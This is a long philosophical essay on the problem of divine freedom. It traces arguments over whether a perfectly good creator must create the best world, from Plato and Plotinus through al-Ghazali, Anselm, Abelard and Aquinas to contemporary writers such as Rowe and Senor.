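# Divine Freedom: Does Perfect Goodness Leave a Creator Any Real Choice?

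## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Divine freedom is whatever freedom God has in acting, especially in creating. Kraay (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, uses the conception of God that dominates the debate: a personal being who exists necessarily, who is all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly rational and perfectly good, and who made and sustains everything that might not have existed. Perfect goodness here means goodness that nothing could surpass and that God has by nature and so could not lack. The traditional view adds that God created freely, and could have made a different universe or none. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if God's goodness settles what God does, God seems to have nothing left to choose.

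The American philosopher William Rowe illustrated the problem with a simple example in an earlier encyclopedia entry, also called *Divine Freedom*. Suppose God can make a universe of dead matter, make a universe of conscious creatures who lead happy and morally good lives, or make nothing. A perfectly good creator would surely make the second universe, because it is better. But if goodness requires that choice, in what sense was God free to make the other universe, or to make nothing?

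In *Whether Whatever God Wills He Wills Necessarily?*, Budziszewski (2024) poses the dilemma that a God whose will need not be good or wise would be an arbitrary tyrant, while a God who cannot do otherwise seems to act under compulsion.

### The argument in steps

1. God is perfectly good by nature, so God could not fail to be perfectly good.
2. Necessarily, a perfectly good being does the best it can.
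3. So God cannot do less than the best.
4. So, where one option is best, God could not have done otherwise than choose it.
5. An agent acts freely only if it could have done otherwise.
6. So God does not freely choose the best.

People often leave step 5 unstated and omit the word "necessarily". Senor (2008), in *Defending Divine Freedom*, points out that the argument is harmless to divine freedom without that word. If a perfectly good God chooses the best, and God is perfectly good, then God *will* choose the best. It doesn't follow that God *must* do so, just as a friend's reliable kindness doesn't show that the friend had no choice about it.

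A possible world is a complete way things could have been. It includes everything, God too if God exists, so it is larger than a universe. If God had created nothing, a world containing only God would have been actual. God can therefore refrain from creating, but cannot avoid making some world actual. Kraay notes that God need not fix every detail of that world, since it may contain random processes or creatures whose free choices shape its history.

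A truth has metaphysical necessity (older writers say absolute necessity) when no one can deny it without contradiction, and such a truth holds in every possible world. Hypothetical necessity is weaker, because something is necessary only given that something else is so. Thomas Aquinas illustrates both in the article *Whether whatever God wills He wills necessarily?* of his *Summa Theologiae*. His example of absolute necessity is that a number must be odd or even. He illustrates hypothetical necessity with Socrates, who need not sit but necessarily sits while he is sitting. Leibniz later added moral necessity, his term for the certainty with which a wise being chooses the best because it is best.

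The argument turns on how these necessities combine. Write □ for "it is metaphysically necessary that". Then:

- From □(if P, then Q) and P, it follows that Q. It does not follow that □Q.
- From □(if P, then Q) and □P, it does follow that □Q.

Necessarily, if John is a bachelor, he is unmarried. But even if John is a bachelor, he could have married, because it was never necessary that he be a bachelor. Let P be "God exists and is perfectly good, wise and powerful" and let Q be "God chooses the best". On the traditional conception, P is itself necessary, so anything that necessarily follows from it, including Q, is necessary too. This is why the words "by nature" in step 1 matter. A good human being can do something bad and become less good, but God, in Rowe's comparison, can no more stop being perfect than the number two can stop being even.

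Senor shows that denying that God's goodness is necessary gains nothing if the goodness is still stable, meaning that God always has it and can do nothing to lose it. In his example, Ray's blindness is stable in this way but not necessary. Ray has excellent eyesight in some possible worlds, but that doesn't help him, because he actually cannot see and can do nothing about it.

### Who denies which step

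Few people deny step 1, but Frances Howard-Snyder does in *Divine Freedom* (2017). She holds that the freedom to do wrong, or at least to do worse than one's best, is a great good, that God therefore has it, and that God is not morally perfect by nature.

Step 2 has more opponents. Robert Adams argued in 1972 that a creator could make a less excellent world out of grace, a love that does not depend on merit, and wrong nobody by doing so. According to the summary of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Rowe answers that perfect goodness involves more than meeting obligations and includes a disposition to achieve as much good as one can. Other philosophers hold that some good reasons permit an act without requiring it. Aquinas limits what God's goodness requires, holding that God necessarily wills that goodness itself but that it is complete without creatures.

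Leibniz and his opponent Samuel Clarke both accept that God will always do what is best, but both reject step 4. Leibniz holds that the worlds God does not choose remain possible in themselves. Clarke holds that God's judgement of what is best is necessary, but that the act following it is not.

Most of the recent dispute is about step 5. Jonathan Edwards and Immanuel Kant each denied, in different ways, that being incapable of wrong makes a will unfree. Senor and Kevin Timpe are among those who now defend freedom without alternatives. Rowe accepts the whole argument and concludes that philosophers must revise their idea of God.

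### Why determinism is not the threat

Debates about human freedom usually begin with determinism, the thesis that past states of the universe, together with the laws of nature, fix everything that happens later. Determinism cannot threaten God's freedom if God made the universe and controls its laws, because then neither can determine what God does. The threat in the six steps comes from God's own character. So a compatibilist about divine freedom holds that God can be free even if God's nature determines every act, and an incompatibilist denies this.

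The difference removes some familiar grounds for step 5. Senor traces the requirement that a free agent be able to refrain to three kinds of case: causes from before the agent's birth have already settled the act, a hypnotist or rogue neurosurgeon controls the agent, or the agent acts from an inner compulsion such as addiction. None of this can happen to God, who has no prehistory, no manipulator and no cravings.

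Kittle (2016), in *Possibilities for Divine Freedom*, thinks Senor has not found all the grounds there are. He imagines Colin, who acquires a trait through chance processes inside him and no choice of his own. The trait sometimes makes Colin pick up the phone and give money to charity. Nothing outside Colin produced the trait and its effects are good, yet Kittle would not praise him for the gifts, because Colin never controlled what made them inevitable. A defender of God's freedom can reply that God's character, unlike Colin's trait, did not come about by any process. It is not obvious whether that makes God more of an author or only removes the question of authorship, and much of the later debate depends on the answer.

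### Four conditions of freedom

Kraay sorts the literature by the condition that each author places on divine freedom.

The most intuitive condition for freedom is **alternative possibilities**: an agent is free only if it could have done otherwise, at the time and in the circumstances of the act. The alternatives need not include wrongdoing. Alvin Plantinga calls only the freedom to choose between right and wrong "morally significant", and a God without that freedom could still choose among several good things. Even so, only a minority of writers on divine freedom think it always requires alternatives.

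Others take freedom to require **no outside constraint**. Walls keep a prisoner from leaving, but nothing constrains God in that way. Brian Leftow considers possible constraints, including logic, the laws of nature, the past and the free choices of creatures. He holds that logic and mathematics arise from God's own nature, and that even if they did not, they would only mark the limits of what is possible. He adds that God permits whatever creatures do and could always stop sustaining them.

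**Responsiveness to reasons** concerns how the agent comes to act. Human beings overlook reasons, misjudge their weight, or see what they ought to do and fail to do it. God does none of these things. God always acts on a decisive reason, and defenders of this condition regard that as the most complete form of freedom, not a loss of it.

The last condition is **being the source of the act**. This requires more than the absence of outside obstacles, since an addict may face none and still not be the source of what the addiction produces. From here on, "the source view" means the view that an agent is free if the action comes from the agent and from nothing outside it, even if the agent could not have done otherwise. Many who adopt this condition hold that God, and not some event within God, causes the act. Critics object that "the agent caused it" doesn't explain how the agent acted for a reason.

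### Three menus

The results of applying the conditions differ from choice to choice. Let numbers represent the overall value of each option open to God, and suppose that God knows these values and can bring about any of the options.

| Condition | One best option: 10 against 7 | Two tied best options: 10 and 10 | Endless series: 1, 2, 3 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative possibilities | Fails, unless God could choose the 7 | Holds between the two tens | Holds, if more than one number is acceptable |
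| No outside constraint | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Holds; reason favours the 10 | Holds if God may pick without a reason for one ten over the other | Holds if "good enough" can be a reason to stop |
| Being the source | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The six-step argument applies fully when God chooses between a world rated 10 and a world rated 7. If God could never have chosen the world rated 7, it may also seem that this world was never possible. That leads towards modal collapse, the result that only what is actual is possible.

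If two possible worlds tie for best at 10, God has an alternative, though perhaps not one worth having. God still cannot reject both for a world rated 7, and choosing between the two seems as arbitrary as tossing a coin. Edward Wierenga objects that such a God would be free only where it makes no difference what God does. The usual comparison is with the donkey in the philosophers' fable, which starves between two equal bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. But God, unlike the donkey, cannot decline to choose, since some world has to be actual, so simply picking one seems rational enough.

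Numerical ratings also leave out cases where neither option is better and the two are not equal. Kraay reports William Mann's example of a woman, Teresa, who must choose between serving the dying poor in Calcutta and a great career in opera. Neither life seems better, but they are not equal either, because one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* would not make the opera career the better choice. If two worlds were both rated exactly 10, raising one to 10.1 would make it better. If the best worlds are related as Teresa's two lives are, God's choice among them could express something about God, and the charge that the choice is trivial is much weaker.

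In the endless series, whatever number *n* God picks, *n* + 1 was available and better. No option is best, so step 4 does not apply, and God seems to have plenty of freedom. Rowe then challenges God's goodness instead of God's freedom. He argues that if an all-knowing being makes a world when it could have made a better one, a morally better being is possible.

Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder answered Rowe with a story, which Senor retells. Two gods, Jove and Juno, each use a randomising device to choose among the acceptable worlds. Jove gets world 777 and Juno gets world 999. Juno's world is better, but neither god seems morally better, because they followed the same procedure. Rowe agrees that they are equals but denies that either is perfect. He adds a third god, Thor, who rejects worlds 1 to 800 as not good enough and whose device selects world 888. Thor's world is worse than Juno's,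 yet Rowe ranks Thor above Juno for having the higher standard, though Thor could have set it higher still.

Senor replies that even a perfect being could not do the best where there is no best, so failing to do it reveals no defect of will. That seems right, but it leaves open how high the standard ought to be, and Rowe can fairly ask for an answer.

### Why believers want God to be free

Kittle collects five reasons to think that God is free. God is a person, and freedom seems central to being one. Freedom is a perfection, so the most perfect being should have it. Praise for what God does seems to presuppose that God did it freely. Created things have more significance if God chose to create them, and could have chosen not to, than if they came from God inevitably. And God is supposed to depend on nothing, which is harder to maintain if God could not exist without creatures.

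These reasons do not all call for the same freedom. The appeals to personhood and perfection leave open which of the four conditions matters. Scripture is similarly indefinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Divine Freedom*, which accompanies Kraay's entry, cites Psalm 135, where the Lord does whatever he wills. This describes a will that nothing obstructs, but it does not settle whether God could have willed something else. The significance of creatures and God's independence, by contrast, point to a real possibility of not creating.

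Philosophers disagree about whether God would deserve praise and thanks if he could not have done otherwise. Rowe, in *Can God Be Free?* (2004), maintains that we would then have no reason to thank God for creating us. Many believers have another reason to want God to have alternatives. They explain the evil that people do by the great value of humans being free to do otherwise, and it would be odd to value that freedom so highly in creatures and find none of it in God.

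### Whether to create and what to create

Rowe's picture of the two universes conflates two questions that have separate answers: whether God had to create anything, and whether God had to create this universe in particular. Norman Kretzmann called these the general and the particular problem of creation. In *Why might God create?*, Mawson (2022) labels the two sides of the general problem "Just God", the possible world in which God creates nothing, and "God Plus This Creation", the actual world. On the traditional view, both were open to God.

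Skrzypek (2017), in *A Better Solution to the General Problem of Creation*, sets out an argument for each kind of necessity. The argument that God had to create this universe needs there to be a single best option. The argument that God had to create *something* needs only the claims that God together with some minimally good universe is better than God alone, and that God cannot do less good than was possible. An endless series of ever-better universes doesn't block this second argument. If creating nothing is ranked 0 and the universes are ranked 1, 2, 3 and so on, every universe is better than creating nothing. God could then be free to choose among the universes and still be unable to choose 0.

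The reverse is also possible, with God free to choose whether to create but not what to create. Suppose that creating adds nothing to the value of God's existence, so goodness does not require God to create. If God does create, and the options are worth 10 and 7, goodness might still require God to choose the one worth 10.

Much therefore depends on whether God with a good universe is better than God alone. Skrzypek denies that it is, drawing on Christine Korsgaard's view that nothing is better unless it is better *for* someone. God is the only one who exists in both situations, and nothing can improve God. Creatures who never exist are not worse off for it. Sandra Menssen and Thomas Sullivan also want God to be free not to create, but they reject the related idea that creatures add no value because nothing can add to an infinite God. They think this idea would make the act of creation worthless.

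## Goodness that gives of itself, from Plato to Abelard

The idea that a good maker would share his goodness is older than the doctrine that God creates from nothing. Its classic statement is in Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC whose main speaker, Timaeus, explains how the world came to be. In a passage that one anthology titles *The Creator*, he says that the maker was good, and a good being is never jealous of anything, so the maker wanted all things to be as like himself as they could be. The translation on Perseids, a digital collection of ancient texts, has "envy" instead of "jealousy". The Greek word, *phthonos*, covers the attitude of someone who has a good thing and does not want others to have it too.

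Shortly afterwards Timaeus makes the stronger claim that the best of beings could do only what is fairest. So the *Timaeus* already contains both halves of the problem. The maker wants a good world, which suggests that he has a will, but he could not have made a worse one.

Plato's maker, however, is a craftsman who finds disorder already there and arranges it according to an eternal model. If he could improve it but refused out of ill will, he would plainly be at fault. It is less clear that the argument works for a God who creates from nothing, given Skrzypek's point that creatures who never exist are not worse off for it.

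### Plotinus and the One

Plotinus, who taught in Rome in the third century AD, kept the giving and removed the craftsman. He describes reality as a series of levels, or hypostases. The first is the One, also called the Good, which is so simple that it has no parts and does not even think. From it comes Intellect, which contains Plato's Forms, and from Intellect comes Soul, which gives life and order to the physical world. Plotinus, in *The Three Initial Hypostases*, asks why the One did not simply remain by itself. His answer leaves no room for a decision:

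1. Whatever moves, moves towards something.
2. The One has nothing to move towards, so it does not move.
3. If the One produced Intellect by a movement, that movement would come second and Intellect only third.
4. So the One produces Intellect without assenting to it, decreeing it or stirring in any way.

Plotinus says that Intellect surrounds the One as light surrounds the sun, which does not change in giving out light. He thinks that everything produces something around itself for as long as it lasts. Fire gives out heat, snow makes other things cold, and perfumes scent the air. Whatever is complete produces something, and what is eternally complete does so eternally, though the product is always less than its source. In the next treatise, he uses the metaphor that later writers remembered. Because the One is perfect, seeking nothing and lacking nothing, it "has overflowed".

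These examples are weak support for such a general law. Snow cools things by taking heat from them, and a perfect circle gives off nothing. But Plotinus also has a version of Plato's argument. In *Ennead* V.4 he asks how the most perfect thing could remain within itself, as if it begrudged others a share of itself or lacked the power to give it.

An overflow without assent does not seem very free. In *Ennead* VI.8, Plotinus considers the objection that the Good merely happens to be what it is, has no control over this, and so acts as it must. He begins his reply with human beings. As Five Books' *Ennead VI.8* summarises his position, people are not in control of what they do when they act in ignorance or on false beliefs, and even an action based on true belief is not properly up to them unless it rests on knowledge. Freedom therefore grows as an agent comes closer to the Good. In the *Enneads*,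 Plotinus holds that the soul becomes free when it moves through Intellect towards the Good, and that Intellect is free in its own right. Both get their power over themselves from the Good, so it would be odd if the Good were itself unfree.

Plotinus then argues that the One's will and its being are the same thing. The One has no prior nature that it must obey, and it is what it wills to be. He also denies that freedom requires alternatives. He writes that the ability to do opposite things belongs to something too weak to stay with the best. Kevin Corrigan and John Turner, the editors of *Ennead VI.8*, think that Plotinus genuinely applies words such as "will" and "freedom" to the One, while holding that no language can really express what the One is.

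This is an early form of the source view, and a radical one, since the One is the source even of itself. But the argument concerns the One's freedom in being what it is. It does not show that the One chose to produce anything, and *The Three Initial Hypostases* rules that out. Plotinus therefore does not help a reader who wants God to be free because creatures would matter more if God had chosen to make them.

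### Dionysius and the sun

Around 500, an unknown Christian wrote several treatises under the name of Dionysius, the Athenian whom Paul converts in the Acts of the Apostles. Medieval readers believed Dionysius had written them and gave them an authority close to that of the apostles. Modern scholars call the author Pseudo-Dionysius.

The fourth chapter of Pseudo-Dionysius's *Divine Names* opens with Plotinus's comparison of the Good to the sun. The sun gives light to everything able to receive it simply by being what it is, without reasoning or choosing. In the same way, the Good sends its goodness to all things by its very existence. Later theologians condensed this into the Latin maxim *bonum est diffusivum sui*, "the good spreads itself". The principle that what is good tends by nature to spread its goodness is called the self-diffusion of goodness.

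In *The Works Of Dionysius The Areopagite*, Dionysius the Areopagite's opening comparison to the sun suggests that goodness spreads by nature rather than by will. Later in the chapter, he uses the sun to make other points. Its light reaches everything visible, and anything that stays dark does so because it is unfit to receive light, not because the light is insufficient. All things also turn back towards the light, as they turn back towards the Good. He denies that the sun is a god who made and governs the world. He treats it as an image, but does not specify which of its features apply to God.

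Other passages suggest that God creates by will. Dionysius writes that God's love did not allow itself to remain without offspring and moved God to create. In the next chapter he describes the patterns of creatures in God as "divine and good wills". Perhaps "without choosing" means only that God does not hesitate between options as people do, in which case God could still will what God gives. Or perhaps Dionysius is restating Plotinus in Christian language. The text supports both readings, and later authors disagreed about what the principle implies. Aquinas used it while insisting that creation is free, but Arthur Lovejoy and Norman Kretzmann argued from it that God must create something.

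Christians could also accept that goodness must spread but deny that it must spread to creatures. Cohoe (2022), in *To What Extent Must Creatures Return to the One?*, points out that there have always been alternatives to a wholly necessary universe and a single necessary being with a wholly contingent creation. For Plotinus, Intellect must flow from the One, even if the material world contains some contingency. In classical Christian doctrine, the Father eternally begets the Son, who is fully God. Goodness has then already given itself as completely as it can, and creation is a gratuitous addition. Cohoe concludes that this arguably lessens the pressure on God to create.

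The idea that God's goodness is shared within the Trinity answers the complaint that a God without a world would be keeping his goodness to himself. But it doesn't show that God has no reason to share his goodness beyond himself, and Abelard later used the begetting of the Son to argue that God does have such a reason.

### Al-Ghazali and the two dates

Muslim philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition, above all Ibn Sina (Avicenna), also compared God to the sun. They held that the world has always existed alongside God, as light exists alongside its source, and that God precedes it only as a cause precedes its effect. The theologian and jurist al-Ghazali (c. 1056–1111) attacked twenty of their positions in a work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali* calls a landmark in the history of philosophy.

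Al-Ghazali, in *Tahafut al-Falasifa* (*The Incoherence of the Philosophers*), starts with what he considers the philosophers' cleverest argument. If God once existed without the world, something new must have made the world begin, such as a new power, purpose, means or act of will. But then God, who cannot change, would have changed, and we could ask why that change happened then and not before. If nothing was new, the world should either never have existed or have always existed. A cause produces its effect as soon as all its conditions are met. Likewise, a divorce takes effect as soon as a man pronounces it, unless he has tied it to a later event such as the arrival of the next day.

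Al-Ghazali replies that God could have willed from eternity that the world should begin at a certain time. The philosophers can show that this is unlike human intentions, but not that it is contradictory. The philosophers answer that all the possible starting times are alike, so a will would have no basis for choosing one. In their example, a thirsty man with two identical glasses of water cannot take either unless one seems prettier, lighter or closer to his right hand.

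Al-Ghazali defines will as the attribute whose function is to distinguish a thing from another just like it. He argues that power cannot do this because it extends equally to both of two opposites, and that if will could not do it either, there would be no need to speak of will in addition to power. For him, asking why the will took one thing and not the other is like asking why knowledge grasps its object.

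He then gives his own example of a man who is fond of dates and has two equal ones before him, but can take only one. The philosophers must say either that two dates could never be equal for the man's purposes, which is nonsense, or that he would gaze at them forever, which is absurd. The man will take one. If a human will can choose between equal options, there is no reason to deny that God's can.

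The philosophers' own astronomy causes them the same trouble. They taught that the outermost heaven is a perfectly uniform sphere turning on two fixed poles. Any two opposite points would have served as poles, so why these two? If they reply that the poles have some special property, they give up the uniformity from which they argued that the heavens are round. The directions of rotation are also a problem. The highest sphere turns from east to west and the one below it from west to east, but reversing both would produce the same variety of positions among the stars.

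The example of the dates seems to me to refute the claim that no agent can choose between equals. Cohoe makes the related point that Bach and his mastery explain why the Mass in B Minor exists, and that nobody needs a further explanation of why he did not write a different mass. Some details have outside causes, such as the five-part chorus, which suited the taste of the court in Dresden. God faces no such circumstances, so on this view there may be nothing further to explain.

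It is unclear how much freedom al-Ghazali's reply secures. Cohoe remarks, in criticism of a different theory, that if he has to tip a waiter, having endless ways to pay gives him no significant choice. The possible starting times for the world and positions for the poles are alternatives of this sort. Whether to create a world at all is a much more significant choice, and al-Ghazali's reply works for it only if neither option is better or if God does not choose by what is better. Al-Ghazali leans towards the second answer, since he denies that God acts for a purpose at all. That protects God's freedom, but it comes close to the arbitrary will in Budziszewski's dilemma.

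In his later *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, however, al-Ghazali declared that nothing possible is more excellent than what exists. Muslim theologians argued for centuries over whether that sentence limits God's power. The puzzle of equal options returned in Europe in 1715 and 1716, when Leibniz and Clarke debated it.

### Anselm on doing the best without compulsion

Anselm of Canterbury (1033 to 1109) wanted to maintain that God acts for the best and still deserves thanks for it. In *On Freedom of Choice* he defines freedom as the power to keep the will upright for the sake of uprightness itself. He rejects the definition of freedom as the ability to sin or not to sin, because God and the good angels cannot sin and yet are free.

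Anselm's *Why God Became Man*, a dialogue finished in 1098, applies this to what God does for human beings. Anselm holds that, for God, even the smallest reason to act makes the act necessary, unless a greater reason outweighs it. Boso, his partner in the dialogue, points out that if it would be unfitting for God to leave humanity unsaved, God seems to have had to save it, and he asks why anyone should then be grateful.

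Anselm answers with the example of a man who promises today to make a gift tomorrow, and then makes it willingly. The man must give it or be a liar, but the recipient owes him no less gratitude for that. Anselm holds that what people call necessity in God is only the unchangeableness of God's own honour, which God has from himself alone, and that nothing compels God to act or prevents him from acting.

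The example fits the saving of humanity better than it fits creation. The man was free not to make the promise, but having made it, he was bound to keep it. Likewise, God, having begun a work, might be bound to finish it, by what is called hypothetical necessity. But God never chose to be good, so the example cannot explain how God was free to begin.

Katherin Rogers, author of *Anselm on Freedom* (2008), thinks Anselm's account does not require God to have that choice. On her reading, God inevitably does what is best, which is to create this world, and could not have done otherwise. Creatures need alternatives because they receive everything they have from God and can contribute something of their own only by choosing between real options. God exists from himself, so whatever he does is fully his own. Rogers thus explains why alternatives should matter for human beings but not for God, which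 many defenders of the source view fail to do.

Kevin Staley, replying to an earlier statement of this reading, objects that it blurs the difference between creation and emanation, the outflow Plotinus describes. If the world follows inevitably from what God is, God seems to produce it much as the sun produces light. Rogers can answer that Anselm's God knows the world and wills it because it is good, whereas Plotinus's One assents to nothing. This is a real difference in how the world comes about, but it doesn't affect whether there could have been another world or none, so Staley's objection still has force for anyone who thinks creation requires that possibility.

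### Abelard and the Council of Sens

Peter Abelard (1079 to 1142), the most famous teacher of logic in Paris, drew the conclusion openly. Bernard of Clairvaux's *Capitula Haeresum Petri Abaelardi* lists Abelard's alleged heresies, with extracts from his works. The third is the thesis that God can do, or leave undone, only what he does, and only in the way and at the time that he does it.

The first extract under that heading returns to Plato's argument through the Trinity. Theologians agreed that the Father begot as good a Son as he could, since doing less would have been envious. By the same reasoning, Abelard argues, God makes everything as excellent as he can and never wants to withhold a benefit he could give. Cohoe's classical Christian treats the begetting of the Son as a reason why God need not create, whereas Abelard treats it as the pattern for everything God does. The next extract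 in Bernard's list says that God attends so closely to what is good that the value of the good, rather than the whim of his will, moves him to each act. If every act of God is the best available and comes at the best time, any other act would have been worse or badly timed, and God cannot act in either way.

Abelard applied this to evil as well. In the extracts that Bernard gives, a person consents to an evil if he ought to prevent it and can, but does not. He is innocent if he can prevent it but ought not to, or if he ought to but cannot. God ought not to prevent the evils that occur, because things turn out in the best way they can, and he cannot prevent them, because his goodness could not obstruct a greater good by choosing a lesser one. Abelard thinks that if God could fittingly have prevented them, he would share in the guilt. The defence clears God of blame, but it also means that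 no evil in history could have been absent.

Abelard answered the objection that this makes salvation impossible for anyone God does not save. He held that such a person can be saved, even though God cannot save him, because the possibility depends on what human nature is capable of and not on what God can do. Leibniz later made a similar argument about worlds that God does not choose.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard*, Abelard asked the archbishop of Sens to arrange a public debate with Bernard for 3 June 1140. Bernard eventually agreed, but he secretly arranged for a commission to examine Abelard's works for heresy. When Abelard learned of this, he walked out and left to appeal to the Pope, and the council condemned nineteen propositions. Robl (2003), in *Dating the trial against Peter Abelard*, describes a dispute of more than 800 years over whether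 the council met in 1140 or 1141. CCEL's *Note to the Following Treatise* explains that the bishops passed no sentence on Abelard himself, out of respect for his appeal. The editor of Bernard's list reports that Pope Innocent II ordered Abelard confined and his books burned, and that Abelard gave up his appeal on the advice of Peter the Venerable, the abbot of Cluny.

Abelard complained that his accusers had falsely attributed some of the errors to him, and an opponent's list of extracts is poor evidence for a whole theology. But there is little doubt that he held the thesis about God's power, because he argued for it in his own *Theologia* and admitted there that few people, if any, agreed with him.

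### Peter Lombard's answer

The council condemned the conclusion without showing where the argument failed. Peter Lombard tried to show this in the 1150s in his *Sentences*, which became the standard theology textbook for the rest of the Middle Ages. He finds the premise that God can do only what is good and just ambiguous. It is true if it means that whatever God did would be good and just, but false if it means that God can do only the good and just things he actually does, because he could have done others.

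This blocks the inference from God's justice to a single course of action. In *Ordinatio I/D44*, his commentary on this part of Lombard's textbook, Duns Scotus considers the objection that a God who could depart from the order he has laid down could act in a disorderly way. He answers, much as Lombard does, that God could lay down a different order, and acts that followed it would be orderly too. But Abelard also relies on the claim that God does the *best*, and two courses of action can both be just even if one is better.

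Lombard answers that claim with a dilemma, which Duns Scotus reports in *Ordinatio I/D43*. If the universe could not be better, then either it lacks no good at all, in which case it would be God, or it lacks some good that it has no capacity to receive. But then it would be better if God gave it that capacity, which contradicts the supposition that it could not be better.

The second half is open to question. Scotus uses the same reasoning in an argument he presents for examination, which holds that if God could make anything possible by giving it the capacity to exist, then things would be impossible only because God had not given them that capacity. Few theologians wanted what is possible to depend on God's generosity in that way. Even if Lombard is right that God could improve any universe, Abelard can ask why God stopped at this one. Rowe and the Howard-Snyders were still disputing that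 question eight centuries later.

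## Aquinas: a necessary love of self and a free creation

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225 to 1274), a Dominican friar, began his career by lecturing on Lombard's *Sentences*. He agreed with Lombard that God could have done other things than he does, and he also explained why God's goodness does not determine which universe he makes. He gave this explanation in the *Summa contra Gentiles* and again, more briefly, in the *Summa Theologiae*. Each article of the *Summa Theologiae* opens with objections, gives Aquinas's answer and then replies to the objections. Some of his most important points about God's freedom are in the replies.

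### Ends and means

In *Whether whatever God wills He wills necessarily?* Aquinas says that every faculty tends by nature to an object of its own. Sight tends to colour, and the human will tends to happiness. The proper object of God's will is God's own goodness, so God wills that goodness necessarily.

On Aquinas's view, God wills his own goodness even though he already has it. Keltz (2016), in *Aquinas and the Problem of No Best World*, explains that for Aquinas a will pursues a good it lacks and rests in a good it has. God lacks nothing, so for God to will his own goodness is to delight in it.

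Creatures come in only because of that goodness:

1. God wills his own goodness as an end, and wills everything else for the sake of that end.
2. Whoever wills an end must also will whatever the end cannot be had without, but need not will anything more.
3. God's goodness is complete without creatures, and they can add no perfection to it.
4. So it is not absolutely necessary that God wills creatures.

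Aquinas illustrates the second step with examples of means and ends. Someone who wants to cross the sea has to want a ship, and someone who wants to stay alive has to want food, but a traveller who could walk need not want a horse. Creatures are like the horse, because God can will his own goodness without willing them.

The comparison with a horse is imperfect because a horse makes the journey easier, whereas God gains nothing from creatures. Stump and Kretzmann (1985), in *Absolute Simplicity*, warn against taking creatures as means in the ordinary sense, as if God's goodness were not yet complete. Liccione (1995), in *Mystery and Explanation in Aquinas's Account of Creation*, offers the better comparison of an artist. A good work befits the artist because it reflects what is good in them, and that can be a reason to make it, even though the artist would be good without it.

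A critic could accept that God's goodness is complete without creatures and still reject the first step. Perhaps the end that God necessarily wills includes both his goodness and the sharing of it. Creatures would then be necessary to that end, like the ship. Aquinas gives this critic some support in the preceding article, where he argues that God's will communicates its goodness to others as much as possible.

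Liccione answers by distinguishing what God intends in creating from his reason for creating. God intends to spread his goodness, but his reason is the goodness itself. Creation befits that goodness, which would be no less without it. The argument from ends and means depends on this distinction. If spreading his goodness were an end that God necessarily wills, creation would be necessary, and Kretzmann later charged that Aquinas is committed to this conclusion.

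A related worry is that infinite power would go to waste if God never made anything. Aquinas considers it in *The Power of God*, the part of the *Summa Theologiae* that deals with omnipotence. He replies that something is in vain when it exists for an end and fails to reach it. The effects of God's power exist for the sake of that power, not the other way around, so the power would not be in vain even if it produced nothing.

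Aquinas therefore relies on two of the four conditions of freedom. God has no alternative to loving himself, but Aquinas still calls this love free. According to Stump and Kretzmann, he does so because nothing outside God causes it. Human beings also want happiness by nature, but something else gave them that nature. God's love of himself comes from God alone and follows from a perfect understanding of what is good. For creation, Aquinas also requires alternatives, because God makes a selection when he creates.

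### Necessity on a supposition

Aquinas still has to explain how an unchanging God can create freely. If God wills to create, he cannot stop willing it or turn out not to have willed it. Aquinas accepts this, but only as a hypothetical necessity, in the way that Socrates must be sitting if he is sitting. It does not follow that God had to will creation in the first place.

God's eternity makes the position stranger. Before Socrates sat down, he could have decided not to sit. But in the *Summa contra Gentiles* Aquinas reasons that God's power never shrinks, so God can still do whatever he could once do. Since God cannot now fail to will what he has willed, there was never a time when he could have failed to will it. The claim that God could have created nothing therefore does not refer to a time before he had decided. Stump and Kretzmann take it to mean that no contradiction follows from "God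 does not create" alone.

This kind of necessity extends from one thing God wills to others. If God wills that a human being exist, he has to will a rational soul too, since nothing could be human without one. If God promises Abraham descendants, he has to keep the promise, just as the man in Anselm's example has to give the gift he promised. None of this shows that God had to create human beings or make any promises.

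The fifth objection in the article, which Aquinas takes from the Muslim philosopher Averroes, is harder to answer. Something open to two outcomes, the objection goes, will produce neither until something else inclines it to one of them. So if God's will is open to creating and to not creating, some cause prior to God must have determined whether he would create.

Aquinas replies that this is true of causes that are contingent by nature. God's will is necessary by nature, and it "determines itself" to things with which it has no necessary connection. The *Summa contra Gentiles* adds that an agent can be undetermined because of a defect, like a person in doubt who has not yet found enough premises to reach a conclusion, or because of mastery, like a craftsman who could do the same work equally well with different tools. Aquinas thinks God is like the craftsman, because the perfection of his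 will does not depend on which creatures it chooses, or on whether it chooses any.

This answers the charge that God would need something outside himself to move his will, but it does not explain why his will determines itself one way rather than another. The example of the tools also assumes that the options are equally good, and Aquinas denies that all universes are equally good.

### A wisdom not tied to one order

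In *Whether God can do what He does not?* Aquinas rejects two views on which God could not have done anything else. The first is that God acts by natural necessity, as an olive seed can produce only an olive tree. Aquinas had already argued against this view in his treatment of God's will in *Summa Theologiae*. A natural agent always produces the same effect unless something prevents it, and the effect matches its nature. God's nature is unlimited, so if he acted this way he would have to produce something unlimited, which is impossible. The universe is limited, so God's intellect and will must have set its limits.

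The second view is essentially Abelard's. It locates the restriction in God's wisdom and justice. Aquinas cannot reply that God's power extends further than God's wisdom, because he holds that in God they are the same thing. He agrees that God can do nothing that could not belong to a wise order. What he denies is that there is only one such order:

1. A wise maker takes the order of a work from the end it serves.
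2. Where the end is proportionate to the things made for it, it limits the maker to one definite order.
3. God makes things for the sake of his own goodness, which exceeds them beyond all proportion.
4. So God's wisdom is not limited to any one order of things.

Someone who sets out to glorify God in music, as in Cohoe's example of Bach, can do it in many ways. This is closer to what Aquinas has in mind than the case of a locksmith, who has little choice about the shape of a key for a particular lock.

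*Of God and His Creatures*, an English translation of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, gives another argument from craft. An art extends to everything of its kind, so the art of building extends to all houses, not only those builders have built. God's art deals with being as such, so it extends to whatever could exist without contradiction.

Aquinas uses these points to explain a distinction that became standard in medieval theology. God's *absolute* power, which is his power considered by itself, covers everything he could do. His *ordained* power covers what he does in carrying out what he has foreknown and decided. Both terms describe the same power. By his absolute power God could do things he has not planned, but if he did them he would also have planned them, so he could never do anything unplanned.

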